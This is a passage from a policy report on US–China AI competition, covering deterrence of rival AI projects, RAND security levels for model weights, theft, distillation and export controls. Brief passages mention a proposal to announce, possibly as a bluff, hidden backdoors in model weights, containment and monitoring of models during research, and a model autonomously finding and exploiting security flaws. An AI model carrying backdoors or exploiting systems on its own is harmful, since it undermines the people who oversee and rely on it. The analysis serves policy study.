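Hendrycks and Khoja reply that an "intelligence recursion" is a usable red line. They use the term for a large fleet of AIs developing the next generation of AI on their own, rather than helping human researchers do it. They write that in most projections this process takes months to years to produce superintelligence, so rivals would have time to act. They add that a threat can work without a precise red line. American generals have said they might use nuclear weapons in response to a devastating cyberattack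 on critical infrastructure, and no rival has tested exactly where that limit lies.

This is a fair answer to the demand for precise red lines, but a state may still be unable to tell whether a rival has crossed one. AIs that help researchers differ only in degree from AIs that replace them, and most of the evidence is inside the company. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* doubts that rivals can follow each other's progress well enough for MAIM to work. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility would make any race for superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that inspections would help. If they are right, tighter secrecy is itself dangerous, because a rival that cannot tell whether a recursion has begun may attack too early.

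Soon after the paper appeared, three RAND analysts raised a different objection in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). They argued that a state that gives up its AI program under threat loses about as much as one whose program a rival destroys, so it may as well keep going and hope that the attack never comes or doesn't work. In nuclear deterrence, by contrast, a country that holds back avoids the destruction of its cities.

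Hendrycks and Khoja concede that some states might race anyway, but they think the threat would still slow such a state by forcing it to spend money on protecting its project. If the state did so while refusing transparency and negotiation, they argue, other countries would have "ample confirmation of the rival's belligerent intentions." That inference is risky, since a government might protect its data centers simply because other governments were threatening to attack them. American planners assumed the worst about the Moscow shield in much the same way.

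Delaney estimated about a 70 percent chance that China would expect superintelligence in American hands to disempower it. If it did, he saw a 60 percent chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and if that happened, a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. This puts the probability of the whole sequence at about 25 percent. These are one person's guesses, but even someone who shares them should take the danger of removing a rival's options seriously, because the first two steps alone imply a 42 percent chance of serious attacks.

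### The case for hardening

Some critics think that protecting AI projects from attack would make the world safer, the reverse of what the ABM comparison implies. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that MAIM "inverts the true logic of Cold War MAD," or mutual assured destruction. MAD made a first strike futile, whereas MAIM requires both countries to stay ready to launch one and to remain exposed to one. Rehman and colleagues had already warned that because the countries have so little reliable information about each other's progress, the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror."

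Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that they also make such attacks less likely to succeed. Both countries would hide and disperse parts of their AI infrastructure, harden it against physical and digital attack, and keep spare capacity. On this view, a fortified data center is like a missile in a hardened silo, which Jervis classed as purely defensive. Hendrycks and his coauthors see it more as a shield over a city, because it would let a country do what its rivals could otherwise prevent.

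Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM is a form of preemption rather than retaliation, closer to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. This answers Mazarr's complaint about the analogy but weakens their own use of the ABM Treaty, because the treaty protected each country's ability to retaliate, not its ability to attack first.

The disagreement depends heavily on how suddenly superintelligence would arrive. Hendrycks and Khoja fear that a recursion could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming advantage, and that hardened projects would then allow one country to break away. Mazarr expects many small steps, with faster progress in some fields than in others and years of delay before discoveries become military or economic power. If he is right, no country would suddenly become able to impose its will on the rest. A rival could accept the leader protecting its data centers and weights,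 because being several months behind would not be a disaster.

Mazarr admits that what governments believe will matter as much as what is true. He reports that Chinese experts mostly saw the competition as gradual and considered the spread and use of AI as important as having the best model. He thinks the temptation to attack could return if a sudden breakthrough changed their minds. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, take a similar approach without relying on a particular forecast. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop defenses against AI-enabled weapons, so that it could avoid disaster however the technology developed.

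Mazarr's plan also requires the United States to keep investing so that it never falls decisively behind. China would want the same assurance, but it would lose one way of keeping up if American companies secured their model weights against theft.

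## What partial protection of model weights does to a rival's incentives

The calculations about racing treated a country's model weights as either exposed or secure. In practice, a company protects its weights by degrees, and can stop criminals long before it can stop a foreign intelligence service. A thin missile shield can threaten a rival's ability to retaliate after a first strike, so partial protection of weights might also matter more than it seems.

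### RAND's five security levels

RAND grades protection by the most capable attackers it would probably stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor authentication, basic security training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Keeping weights only on servers, hiring outsiders to test security |
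| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, well-funded terrorists, disgruntled employees | Letting few people use the weights, and only through software that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading intelligence agencies | Isolating the weights, using hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Cutting the network off from the outside world, supervising everyone who enters |

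SL4 and SL5 differ partly in how often the attacks they are meant to stop can occur. A leading agency can carry out the standard operations covered by SL4 more than 100 times a year, but even the most capable states mount only a handful of the top-priority operations covered by SL5. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 not yet possible and thought companies would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it.

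The upper levels are also less certain than the table suggests. RAND interviewed 32 experts, who largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. So neither a company nor a rival government can be sure which attackers the company has shut out.

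### Where the leading laboratories stand

In a talk in May 2025, Thiergart (2025, *Security*) gave a personal estimate that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, a few might have started on SL4, and some were much further behind. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, cited a harsher assessment by the firm Gladstone AI that Chinese intelligence could probably already access American model weights.

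The companies' security commitments varied in 2025. Nevo, who had led the RAND study, complained that year in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 even for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and that OpenAI had not committed to any specific security measures. Anthropic had a stricter standard for its more capable models, requiring them to be "highly protected against non-state attackers" trying to steal the weights. That standard is close to SL3 and does not cover major states.

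When Anthropic revised its policy in February 2026, it wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some of the strongest safeguards it had once envisioned, such as making its models highly robust against misuse by states, would probably be difficult or impossible for one company to achieve alone. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company now thinks some of its old commitments make sense only if competitors match them, and gives RAND's security levels as an example. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's review, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic recommends SL4 for the whole industry, including protection against a company's own chief executive. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July and has a separate section of recommendations for the industry.

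OpenAI's recent safeguards are mostly meant to control its models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes isolated environments that contain models during research, followed by monitoring and then protection against misuse. This isolation can also make theft harder, although that isn't its main purpose.

The best-protected companies are therefore probably at about SL3 in late 2026, with some SL4 measures. This is an inference from old estimates and public commitments, because companies have good reason not to publish the details of their defenses.

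Governments are starting to demand more security from AI developers. An Illinois law that takes effect on January 1, 2027 will require large developers to protect their weights against theft and tampering, according to *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights* (Nee). At the end of November, *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argued that Washington should take responsibility for these companies' security instead of leaving it to them as a business decision.

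### What the top level would cost

Nevo estimated that full-scale SL5 data centers would cost tens of billions of dollars and proposed a two-to-three-year government effort to develop the necessary tools. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025 that includes security engineers from the leading laboratories. The task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* warns that, on the present path, companies will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5.

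The group published a first draft of its standard in March 2026. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. They would keep the weights in enclaves inside a network with no outside connection. Each enclave would have to fit in one building, and staff would carry large transfers between enclaves on encrypted drives. The draft mainly covers the slowest work, such as constructing buildings and persuading chipmakers to add security features, because companies cannot rush it.

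Slower research may be a bigger obstacle than the expense. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their limits on data transfers might prevent training one model across several distant sites. In the 2025 talk, Thiergart said that dividing up information as strictly as secret government programs do would be prohibitively burdensome, and asked whether a company could still serve customers at SL5. RAND's experts disagreed most about measures like these, both on how much they would help and how much they would slow people down.

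If full security slowed research by a fifth, a company would need 15 months to do what now takes 12. Brundage wrote in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor, so a three-month delay could cost a company its lead. The delay would also partly offset a foreign rival's loss of the chance to steal the weights.

Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, nevertheless thinks companies can protect their best weights at a bearable cost. The files are very large, and almost nobody needs to handle them, since employees and customers can use a model without having a copy. A company can therefore limit what leaves the data center and require several people to approve any transfer of the weights. Brundage compares the weights to the secret cryptographic keys behind internet security, which billions of people rely on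 and which their owners routinely keep safe. He is much less hopeful about protecting algorithmic insights, because an employee can remember one and pass it on in a sentence or two.

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's large file size protects it less than people had assumed, which weakens the argument from size. Brundage's other point, that few people need direct access, does not depend on size.

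### Protection that stops criminals but not major states

The MAIM proposal would protect weights from terrorists and disloyal employees but not from superpowers. This is roughly SL3 security. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that keeping out a superpower would mean moving staff to an isolated site and removing many of them. They say that more than a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies are Chinese nationals.

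A company that protects its model weights at SL3 denies little to a rival like China, which can still steal them if it tries hard enough. The company's lead is no more durable than before, so the rival has no new reason to race or attempt sabotage.

China might still object to what the protection could become, as it did with the THAAD radar. SL3 is a step toward SL4, which Anthropic publicly recommends. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic also promises a "major hardening of our internal systems" against attempts to compromise its weights and training. But this objection would be to where the program is heading, and stopping at SL3 for good would remove most of the reason for it.

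One proposal from Hendrycks and colleagues would make stolen weights less useful to a rival even at SL3, though the rival could still steal them. Companies could announce that their weights contain hidden backdoors, meaning flaws the owner could exploit, and the announcement could be a bluff. A state that stole the weights might then hesitate to use them for anything important.

SL4 would change more because it would stop most standard operations, so a rival would have to use one of its few top-priority operations for each theft. The rival could still steal a model it badly wanted, but it could no longer count on getting every new one. If the leading company released five important models in a year and the rival could steal only one, the rival would fall behind again as soon as the next came out.

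### Theft before a window closes

A rival that can see protection improving has a reason to act early. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a country's pursuit of an AI "superweapon" could tempt rivals "to act before their window closes." They do not apply this warning to weight security. The discussion below is inference about how it might apply, not evidence of how spies behave.

Suppose that a rival has a 60 percent chance of stealing an American model today, and that new protection will cut the chance to 10 percent in a year. Today's model is worth 100 points to the rival and next year's will be worth 300. An attempt costs 40 points in exposed agents and possible retaliation. The rival can make only one attempt, because trying will reveal how it gets in. Its expected gain is the chance of success times the value of the model, minus the cost:

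| | Steal now | Steal next year |
|---|---|---|
| Security stays the same | 20 | 140 |
| Security improves | 20 | −10 |

The rival waits for the better model if security stays the same or improves only slightly, because that is the better choice as long as next year's attempt has more than a 20 percent chance of success. If security improves as planned, the rival steals now.

The result depends on the rival holding back to protect its access. If it could try every year without revealing anything, it would steal today's model regardless of changes in security. If the rival lost 70 points by making an attempt, stealing today's model would not be worthwhile even if it were about to lose its chance. So better protection speeds up only thefts that are already worthwhile but that the rival is postponing to steal a better model later.

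States may postpone attacks. RAND notes that using an undiscovered software flaw risks revealing it, which would spoil it for other operations. But states clearly do much of their spying without waiting for the best moment. Arnold quotes a former FBI director who said the bureau opened a new investigation related to China every 12 hours. The closing window would mostly affect a rival's best and most secret means of access.

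A burst of theft would not be a disaster for strategic stability, because copying a file destroys nothing. It would not solve the rival's problem either, because the stolen model would soon be out of date and the next one would be too well protected to steal. Sabotage is more dangerous. RAND's levels are about theft, but the SL5 draft also covers tampering and disruption, so a rival that expects companies to adopt the draft would expect to lose the options of theft and sabotage at about the same time.

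Thiergart argued that the incentive for sabotage will rise steeply if two countries are nearly level when AI begins to automate AI research, because even a short interruption might then be decisive. If the Institute for Security and Technology is right that this automation will begin before companies reach SL5, a rival would have its strongest reason to attack just before that protection is ready.

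Both Nevo and the task force want companies to have the option of SL5 without necessarily using it. This makes sense for the companies, because preparing for SL5 slows research much less than operating at it. A rival may see it differently, because a company with suitable buildings and chips, able to reach SL5 in six months, would have something like the "base" for a nationwide defense that the ABM Treaty banned. The task force has also published its target dates, so a rival knows roughly how long it has.

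Keeping the new protection secret might not help. A rival that did not know about it would have no reason to hurry, but large secure data centers are hard to hide, and a government that discovered them might assume it had less time than it actually had.

### Export controls and moderate security

If moderate weight security resembles a thin missile shield, export controls on AI chips might correspond to the first strike. They slow the rival's own program, so even moderate protection of the weights might be enough to keep it behind.

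Some supporters of stronger security see it as a complement to export controls. Brundage expects American companies to pull further ahead if the controls stay in place, and points out that stolen know-how is useful only to someone with the hardware to apply it. Neither he nor Arnold, who also discusses export controls, compares the combination to a first strike and a shield. That comparison is again this report's own inference, and a small example shows how far it holds.

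Suppose a rival can match a new American model in 6 months by its own work, or in 18 months if export controls limit its chips. If it steals the weights, it has the model after 1 month. Its average delay, in months, is then:

| Chance of theft | Without export controls | With export controls |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 3.0 | 7.8 |
| 30% | 4.5 | 12.9 |
| 10% | 5.5 | 16.3 |
| None | 6.0 | 18.0 |

With invented numbers, cutting the chance of theft from 60 to 30 percent lengthens a rival's delay by 1.5 months without export controls and by 5.1 months with them. A rival under export controls with a 60 percent chance of theft is further behind than a rival that faces no controls but can steal nothing. Protection adds more delay under export controls whenever the controls slow the rival's own work more than they slow theft. The parallel with missile defense is sound in this respect, because each policy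 makes the other more effective.

The parallel is weaker in what the protection has to stop. A first strike destroys most of the warheads that the shield would otherwise face, but export controls don't reduce the number or skill of a rival's spies and hackers, who need to succeed only once. If each attempt has a 10 percent chance of success and the attempts are independent, nine attempts have a 61 percent chance of producing at least one copy. Moderate security against a major state therefore has to mean something like SL4, which makes serious attempts rare. SL3 would leave the rival's access intact with or without export controls.

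A state with few chips could not run a stolen model across its whole economy, so securing the weights would do it little economic harm. But a small number of chips might be enough for a weapons laboratory or a hacking unit, and stealing the model would save it a training run that it could not carry out itself. Securing the weights would therefore hurt a rival under export controls most in the military uses that its government is likely to care about most.

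Some of the export controls are already in force, so a rival does not have to imagine this combination as it would a nuclear first strike. If Chinese planners see the weights becoming harder to steal as well, they could reasonably suspect a single policy of keeping China behind, even if different people chose the two measures for different reasons. Hendrycks and colleagues would tighten control of chips but leave the weights within reach of a superpower's spies. They mainly want to keep chips and weights from terrorists, but their approach also leaves China a way to catch up.

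### The danger of leaving weights exposed

Weak security is also risky because terrorists or criminals could obtain a dangerous model. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that if someone published the weights of a model that could help make biological weapons, anyone could keep a copy, and that terrorists are much more likely than states to use such weapons. A company at SL2, the level DeepMind was planning in 2025, would not reliably stop a criminal syndicate or a disgruntled employee.

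Leaving the weights within a major state's reach adds to this risk. If a state steals a copy, the original owner cannot control how well that state protects it. A criminal group that could not break into an American company might be able to steal the model from a foreign agency or one of its contractors. Stopping at SL3 keeps criminals from taking the weights directly but not from getting them this way.

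AI may make SL3 harder to maintain. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reported that the company's Astra model could, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In 2024 RAND expected such abilities mainly from states. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws, but Nevo expects them to adopt new tools more slowly than attackers do. A company may soon need SL4 measures to keep out the criminals SL3 was supposed to stop, and those measures would also block most standard operations by a rival state.

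## How much longer a lead lasts when the weights are secure

If a company keeps a rival state's spies from stealing its weights, the rival has to catch up some other way. The protection adds little to the company's lead if one of those ways is nearly as fast as theft, and more if they are all much slower.

### The fastest route left

A rival can match a new model by stealing its weights, by distilling it, by using leaked insights or by doing its own research. It draws level as soon as the fastest of these works, so

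lead = the shortest of the times for theft, distillation, leaked insights and independent work

Securing the weights stops a rival from catching up by stealing them, but not by other routes. If theft would have been the fastest route, the lead lasts longer by the extra time the next fastest route takes. If another route was already faster, securing the weights doesn't lengthen the lead.

Suppose that a rival needs 1 month to steal and run a new model, 8 months to match it with the help of leaked insights and 12 months to match it alone, counting from the day the leader finishes training. Distillation takes 3 months, but the rival cannot begin until the leader lets customers use the model. The lead then depends on what the leader secures and whether it releases the model:

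| What the leader secures | Model released at once | Model never released |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 month | 1 month |
| Weights | 3 months | 8 months |
| Weights and insights | 3 months | 12 months |

Securing the weights adds 2 months to the lead on the released model and 7 months to the lead on the unreleased one. Securing the insights as well adds another 4 months, but only if the model stays unreleased, because a rival can catch up faster by distilling a released model than by using the insights.

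Many companies use a model internally before selling access to it. If the weights are secure, each of the first 5 months of delay adds a month to the lead. After that, the rival does better by using leaked insights than by waiting for the release. If the weights are exposed, delay adds nothing, because a rival can steal the model before its release.

Theft is uncertain, so these figures are the extremes. If better security cuts the chance of theft from 60 percent to 10 percent, the average lead rises from 1.8 to 2.8 months for the released model and from 3.8 to 7.3 months for the unreleased one.

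### How far behind the best Chinese models are

The closest public measure of the American lead compares open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones, which customers can use only through the developer. The best closed models are American and the best open one is Chinese.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured each major open model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as high. Kimi K3.1 Pro, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. By December 3 the gap had grown to 93 days because no better open model had appeared in the meantime. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

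Other estimates are longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average gap of three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. On Epoch AI's index of general ability, the four-month gap was about as large as the improvement from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. *How far behind are open models?* compared scores on 17 tests and found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can train a model toward questions they have seen, sometimes unintentionally, so the private tests are probably the better guide.

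The gap is also wider in hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the best open model of October 2026 level with the closed models of six to seven months earlier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, found a gap of four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025. One possible reason the gap is wider in hacking is that American companies train their models to refuse many hacking requests, which leaves rivals fewer answers to copy.

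None of these figures measures the lead of an unreleased model. Raschka warns that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If an American company finishes a model in June and releases it in September, and a Chinese company matches it in November, the public gap is two months but the real lead is five. Chinese companies may also hold models back, which would make the real lead shorter.

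The closest thing to a test of keeping a model unreleased is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offered only to selected organizations in April 2026. About five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that a Chinese open model, GLM-5.3, was also strong at building complete attacks on software without human help. So withholding Mythos Preview did not produce anything like a 12-month lead in this skill. But GLM-5.3's developer, Z.AI, had collected billions of tokens of output from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by the middle of the year, according to an American government advisory. A company that withholds its best model can therefore still lose its lead to distillation if a competitor sells one that is nearly as good.

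### What distillation explains

In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI published an advisory titled *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of gathering output from American models on a huge scale since at least late 2024, in breach of the developers' terms and probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They call distillation the "core" of these companies' strategy and say it significantly shortens development and cuts the cost of training. They also allege that Moonshot AI used a significant amount of output from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

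The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, seven months before OpenAI released GPT-5. The agencies may have had later versions of the DeepSeek models in mind.

China does not treat distillation as wrong. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried in AsiaOne, reports that American officials raised the subject at a meeting in Chengdu in July. According to a US official, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but promised nothing concrete. Distillation is not illegal, and developers in many countries use it.

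The same official said Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people who know the Chinese developers' work told Reuters it was one of several factors, along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. In a Just Security article, Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, calls it part of the reason for China's rapid progress. Both governments have a stake in the explanation. If Chinese companies caught up mainly by copying, American officials do not have to conclude that their export controls failed, and Chinese officials have the opposite interest.

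Changes in the gap between American and Chinese models might eventually show whether distillation is the main reason it is so small. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, predicted that models built on distillation would suffer as American companies got better at detecting it, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Eight months later the best Chinese open model was still only about three months behind. That counts a little against distillation being the main reason, but only if detection has improved, and the companies have published too little to show whether it has.

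A rival that depends on distillation can follow a leading developer closely but has no way to overtake it. The Reuters investigation found that distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for powerful chips. It describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that used about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 to help train one of Alibaba's models. The researchers themselves warned that relying heavily on the method could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. Brundage thought in 2025 that observers overrated distillation, since DeepSeek's R1 still fell short of OpenAI's best models on various tests.

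Catching up may also get harder. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed laboratories could pull ahead by training their models directly on user feedback. A rival that sees only the model's answers does not get that feedback.

### Independent work and leaked know-how

A rival that cannot distill a model has to work out how to build one. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), reports that between 2012 and 2023 better techniques halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain in efficiency each year.

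This rate allows a rough estimate of how long independent work takes. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, a ratio of roughly seven to one. They also report that the capacity added worldwide each quarter has been growing 2.5 times a year. If China's total grows at that rate while techniques improve 2.8 times a year, Chinese developers can do seven times as much each year as the year before. They would then need about 12 months to do what American developers can do now. In general,

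months behind = 12 × ln(ratio of computing power) ÷ ln(yearly growth)

If Chinese developers obtained a secret technique that halved the computing power they needed, the ratio would fall from 7 to 3.5 and the delay from 12 months to about 8. If export controls held the growth of China's computing power to a factor of 1.5 a year, independent work would take about 16 months instead of 12.

The estimate is crude. It uses a rate of improvement from before 2024, and it assumes that both countries spend the same share of their chips on training and that Chinese researchers keep improving their techniques without American help. But the result is three or four times the gap that Raschka measured, so Chinese developers are evidently doing better than expected from their hardware alone. The difference could come from distillation, published research, good engineering or a decision to devote more of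 their chips to training.

Leaks of know-how are hard to prevent because insights are held in many places. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues name code, documents, messages and people's memories, and list 44 ways an outsider might obtain the insights. The experts they consulted rated spies and careless staff as serious dangers even when the adversary was weak. An employee can give something away in a casual conversation or a conference talk. Axios reports that the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer in 2024 on charges of stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies.

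RAND's new scale for protecting insights has five levels, like the one for weights. The top two call for isolated buildings, government-style vetting and limits on researchers' travel and communication. RAND expects these measures to reduce productivity more than the equivalent measures for weights, because they interfere with everyday work. It says a company might reasonably protect its weights at the fourth level and its insights only at the second. If companies make that choice, the realistic lead for an unreleased model is the 8 months in the table's middle row, not the 12 months in the row below.

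Securing the weights can also cut off a rival's access to research insights. RAND notes that a model's weights can reveal some of the techniques behind it, and Banerjee observes in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that anyone able to steal the weights has probably stolen research secrets as well. The same defenses may therefore slow both kinds of theft somewhat.

### Whether a state has stolen a leading model

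No company or government appears to have publicly confirmed that a foreign state stole the weights of a leading model. The September advisory accuses Chinese companies of collecting models' answers, and the Google indictment concerned trade secrets. RAND's 2024 study counted one or two leaks of leading models, but a leak onto the internet is different from an intelligence service secretly copying a model.

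This silence is weak evidence that no model has been stolen. The owner may not have noticed a theft, and Brundage points out that a company could discover one without the public ever hearing of it. A state that stole a model would also have good reason to keep quiet. Banerjee argues that the company could identify its model if the thief published it or sold access to it, and that the discovery would hurt the state diplomatically.

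How much weight security would lengthen the American lead depends on whether China is already stealing American weights. If it is not, the gaps measured in 2026 are already leads without theft, and perfect security would not lengthen them, though China would lose an option it had not used. If China has been stealing weights and secretly using them to improve its own models, stopping the theft would lengthen the lead, perhaps considerably. The public evidence fits either possibility, though distillation is enough to explain how closely Chinese models have followed released American ones.

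A rival may highly value the option to steal model weights even if it has never used it, especially if it expects American companies to stop releasing their best models. Theft would then be the only way to get those models in a month or so.

### What each route costs

Soviet engineers expected to defeat an American missile shield for a small fraction of its cost. Distillation and leaked insights are similarly inexpensive ways for a rival that cannot steal weights to narrow the lead.

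At RAND's estimate of less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the developer would spend at most $50,000 to produce ten billion tokens of answers. Even if it charged 20 times as much, a rival could buy them for $1 million. The rival's total cost would be much higher, because it would also have to pay people to choose good questions and sort the answers, and to train its own model. But the answers themselves would cost very little compared with the tens of billions of dollars that Nevo estimated for data centers at the top security level.

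| Route | What the rival pays | What the leader pays to close it |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | Up to about $1 billion against the strongest defenses | Tens of billions of dollars, and slower research |
| Distillation | Perhaps millions of dollars for answers, plus training | A less useful product, or lost customers |
| Leaked insights | The cost of recruiting or hiring a few insiders, plus training | Restrictions on how researchers work, talk and travel |
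| Independent work | All the research and training, on scarce chips | Security cannot close it |

The figure for theft comes from the draft standard for top-level security, which assumes an attacker might have that much to spend. Brundage gives about the same figure for Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant, and notes that a single training run may soon cost more. He suggests that weights are secure enough when stealing them costs more than recreating them. If customers can use a model, distillation makes it cheaper to recreate, so a company could meet his test and still lose its lead in a few months.

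As a way to prolong a lead, weight security therefore does badly on Nitze's cost test if the model is on sale. The leader spends billions to gain about 2 months in the example, and the rival replaces the route it lost for a few million dollars. (The leader may have other good reasons to spend the money, such as keeping the weights from terrorists, and the same buildings will protect later models.)

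A rival has no such bargain when the model is unreleased, but then the leader has no sales from it. A private company can rarely afford to keep an expensive model off the market for a year. It would need government funding, or an internal use for the model worth more than the lost sales.

### What a thief can do with the weights

Stolen weights are useful only to someone with enough chips to run them. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to study a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centers in China. They found it had about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest data center, in Tennessee. They expect the Huawei site to remain far behind until at least 2028.

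China is also short of new chips. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia. Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei has put off selling its AI chips abroad because it cannot meet demand at home. To run a stolen model on a large scale, a Chinese agency would have to take chips from other users.

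Estimates of China's total capacity are much less certain than those for a single site. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) count more than 24 gigawatts of data centers in China, compared with 56 in the United States. They note that published figures for China differ by a factor of 15. Their totals include ordinary data centers with few AI chips, so they do not contradict the seven-to-one ratio. The totals suggest, however, that China will have enough buildings and electricity if it can get the chips.

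At a ratio of seven to one, if American companies could run a million copies of a model, Chinese companies could run about 140,000, or 14,000 if they set aside a tenth of their chips. That is plenty for a hacking unit or a weapons laboratory, but it would be a serious handicap in any work where the side with more copies makes more progress, which may include AI research.

The weights also lose their value quickly. Raschka dates Claude Fable 5 to early June 2026 and Fable 5.1 to the start of September, and Epoch AI reported a record score for Fable 5.2 in November. A spy who copied Fable 5 on its first day would have had the best Fable model for less than three months. By November anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored higher than Fable 5 on Raschka's measure. Banerjee says that weights are not worth much to a buyer when open models are only a couple of months behind.

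To keep up through theft alone, a rival would have to steal new weights every two or three months. It would also learn little about building the next model, because, as Banerjee says, weights reveal the architecture and little else. Banerjee makes an exception for an unreleased model that speeds up AI research. If such a model made research five times as fast, a country that stole it could speed up its own work and might even pass the leader, and those gains would outlast the model.

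### What a lead means when research speeds up

Suppose an American company's new model makes its AI research three times as fast, and a Chinese company needs three months to match that model. In those three months, the American company makes as much progress as it used to make in nine. Once the Chinese company has a similar model, it speeds up as well. The lead is still three months, but it now equals nine months of progress at the old pace.

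This simple version probably exaggerates, because part of AI progress comes from adding chips, and faster research does not build the factories that make them. At the growth rates used above, techniques improve 2.8 times a year and computing power grows 2.5 times. If research on techniques went three times as fast while the supply of chips grew as before, the yearly gain would rise from about 7 times to about 57 times (2.8³ × 2.5, using unrounded figures). Two years of growth at the old rate would bring roughly the same gain, so overall progress would be about twice as fast.

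The leads in the example then contain this much progress, in months at the old pace:

| How the rival catches up | Research at its old speed | Only techniques improve 3 times as fast | All progress 3 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft, after 1 month | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Distillation, after 3 months | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Leaked insights, after 8 months | 8 | 16 | 24 |
| Independent work, after 12 months | 12 | 24 | 36 |

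Securing the weights of an unreleased model lengthens the lead from 1 month to 8. At the old pace of research, the extra 7 months set the rival back by 7 months of progress. If research is two to three times faster, they set it back by progress that would have taken 14 to 21 months at the old pace. This assumes that the rival speeds up as much as the leader once it has the same model. But with only a seventh of the leader's chips, the rival could run fewer AI researchers, so it might speed up less, and the lead would keep growing.

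A company with a model like this also has reason not to release it, because the model may be worth more to its own researchers than to customers, and selling access would let rivals distill it. Weight security would therefore prolong a lead the most when the lead was most valuable, and export controls on chips would prolong it further.

It is not clear that AI has already sped up research this much. The nearly threefold yearly gain in efficiency that RAND reports came from human researchers over the decade before 2024. Google DeepMind's accounts of its own work differ. In October 2026 the company reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI was writing most of its production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company attributed the unusually high score of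 its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organizational investment. But in an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, said that AI helping to build its successors was a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*.

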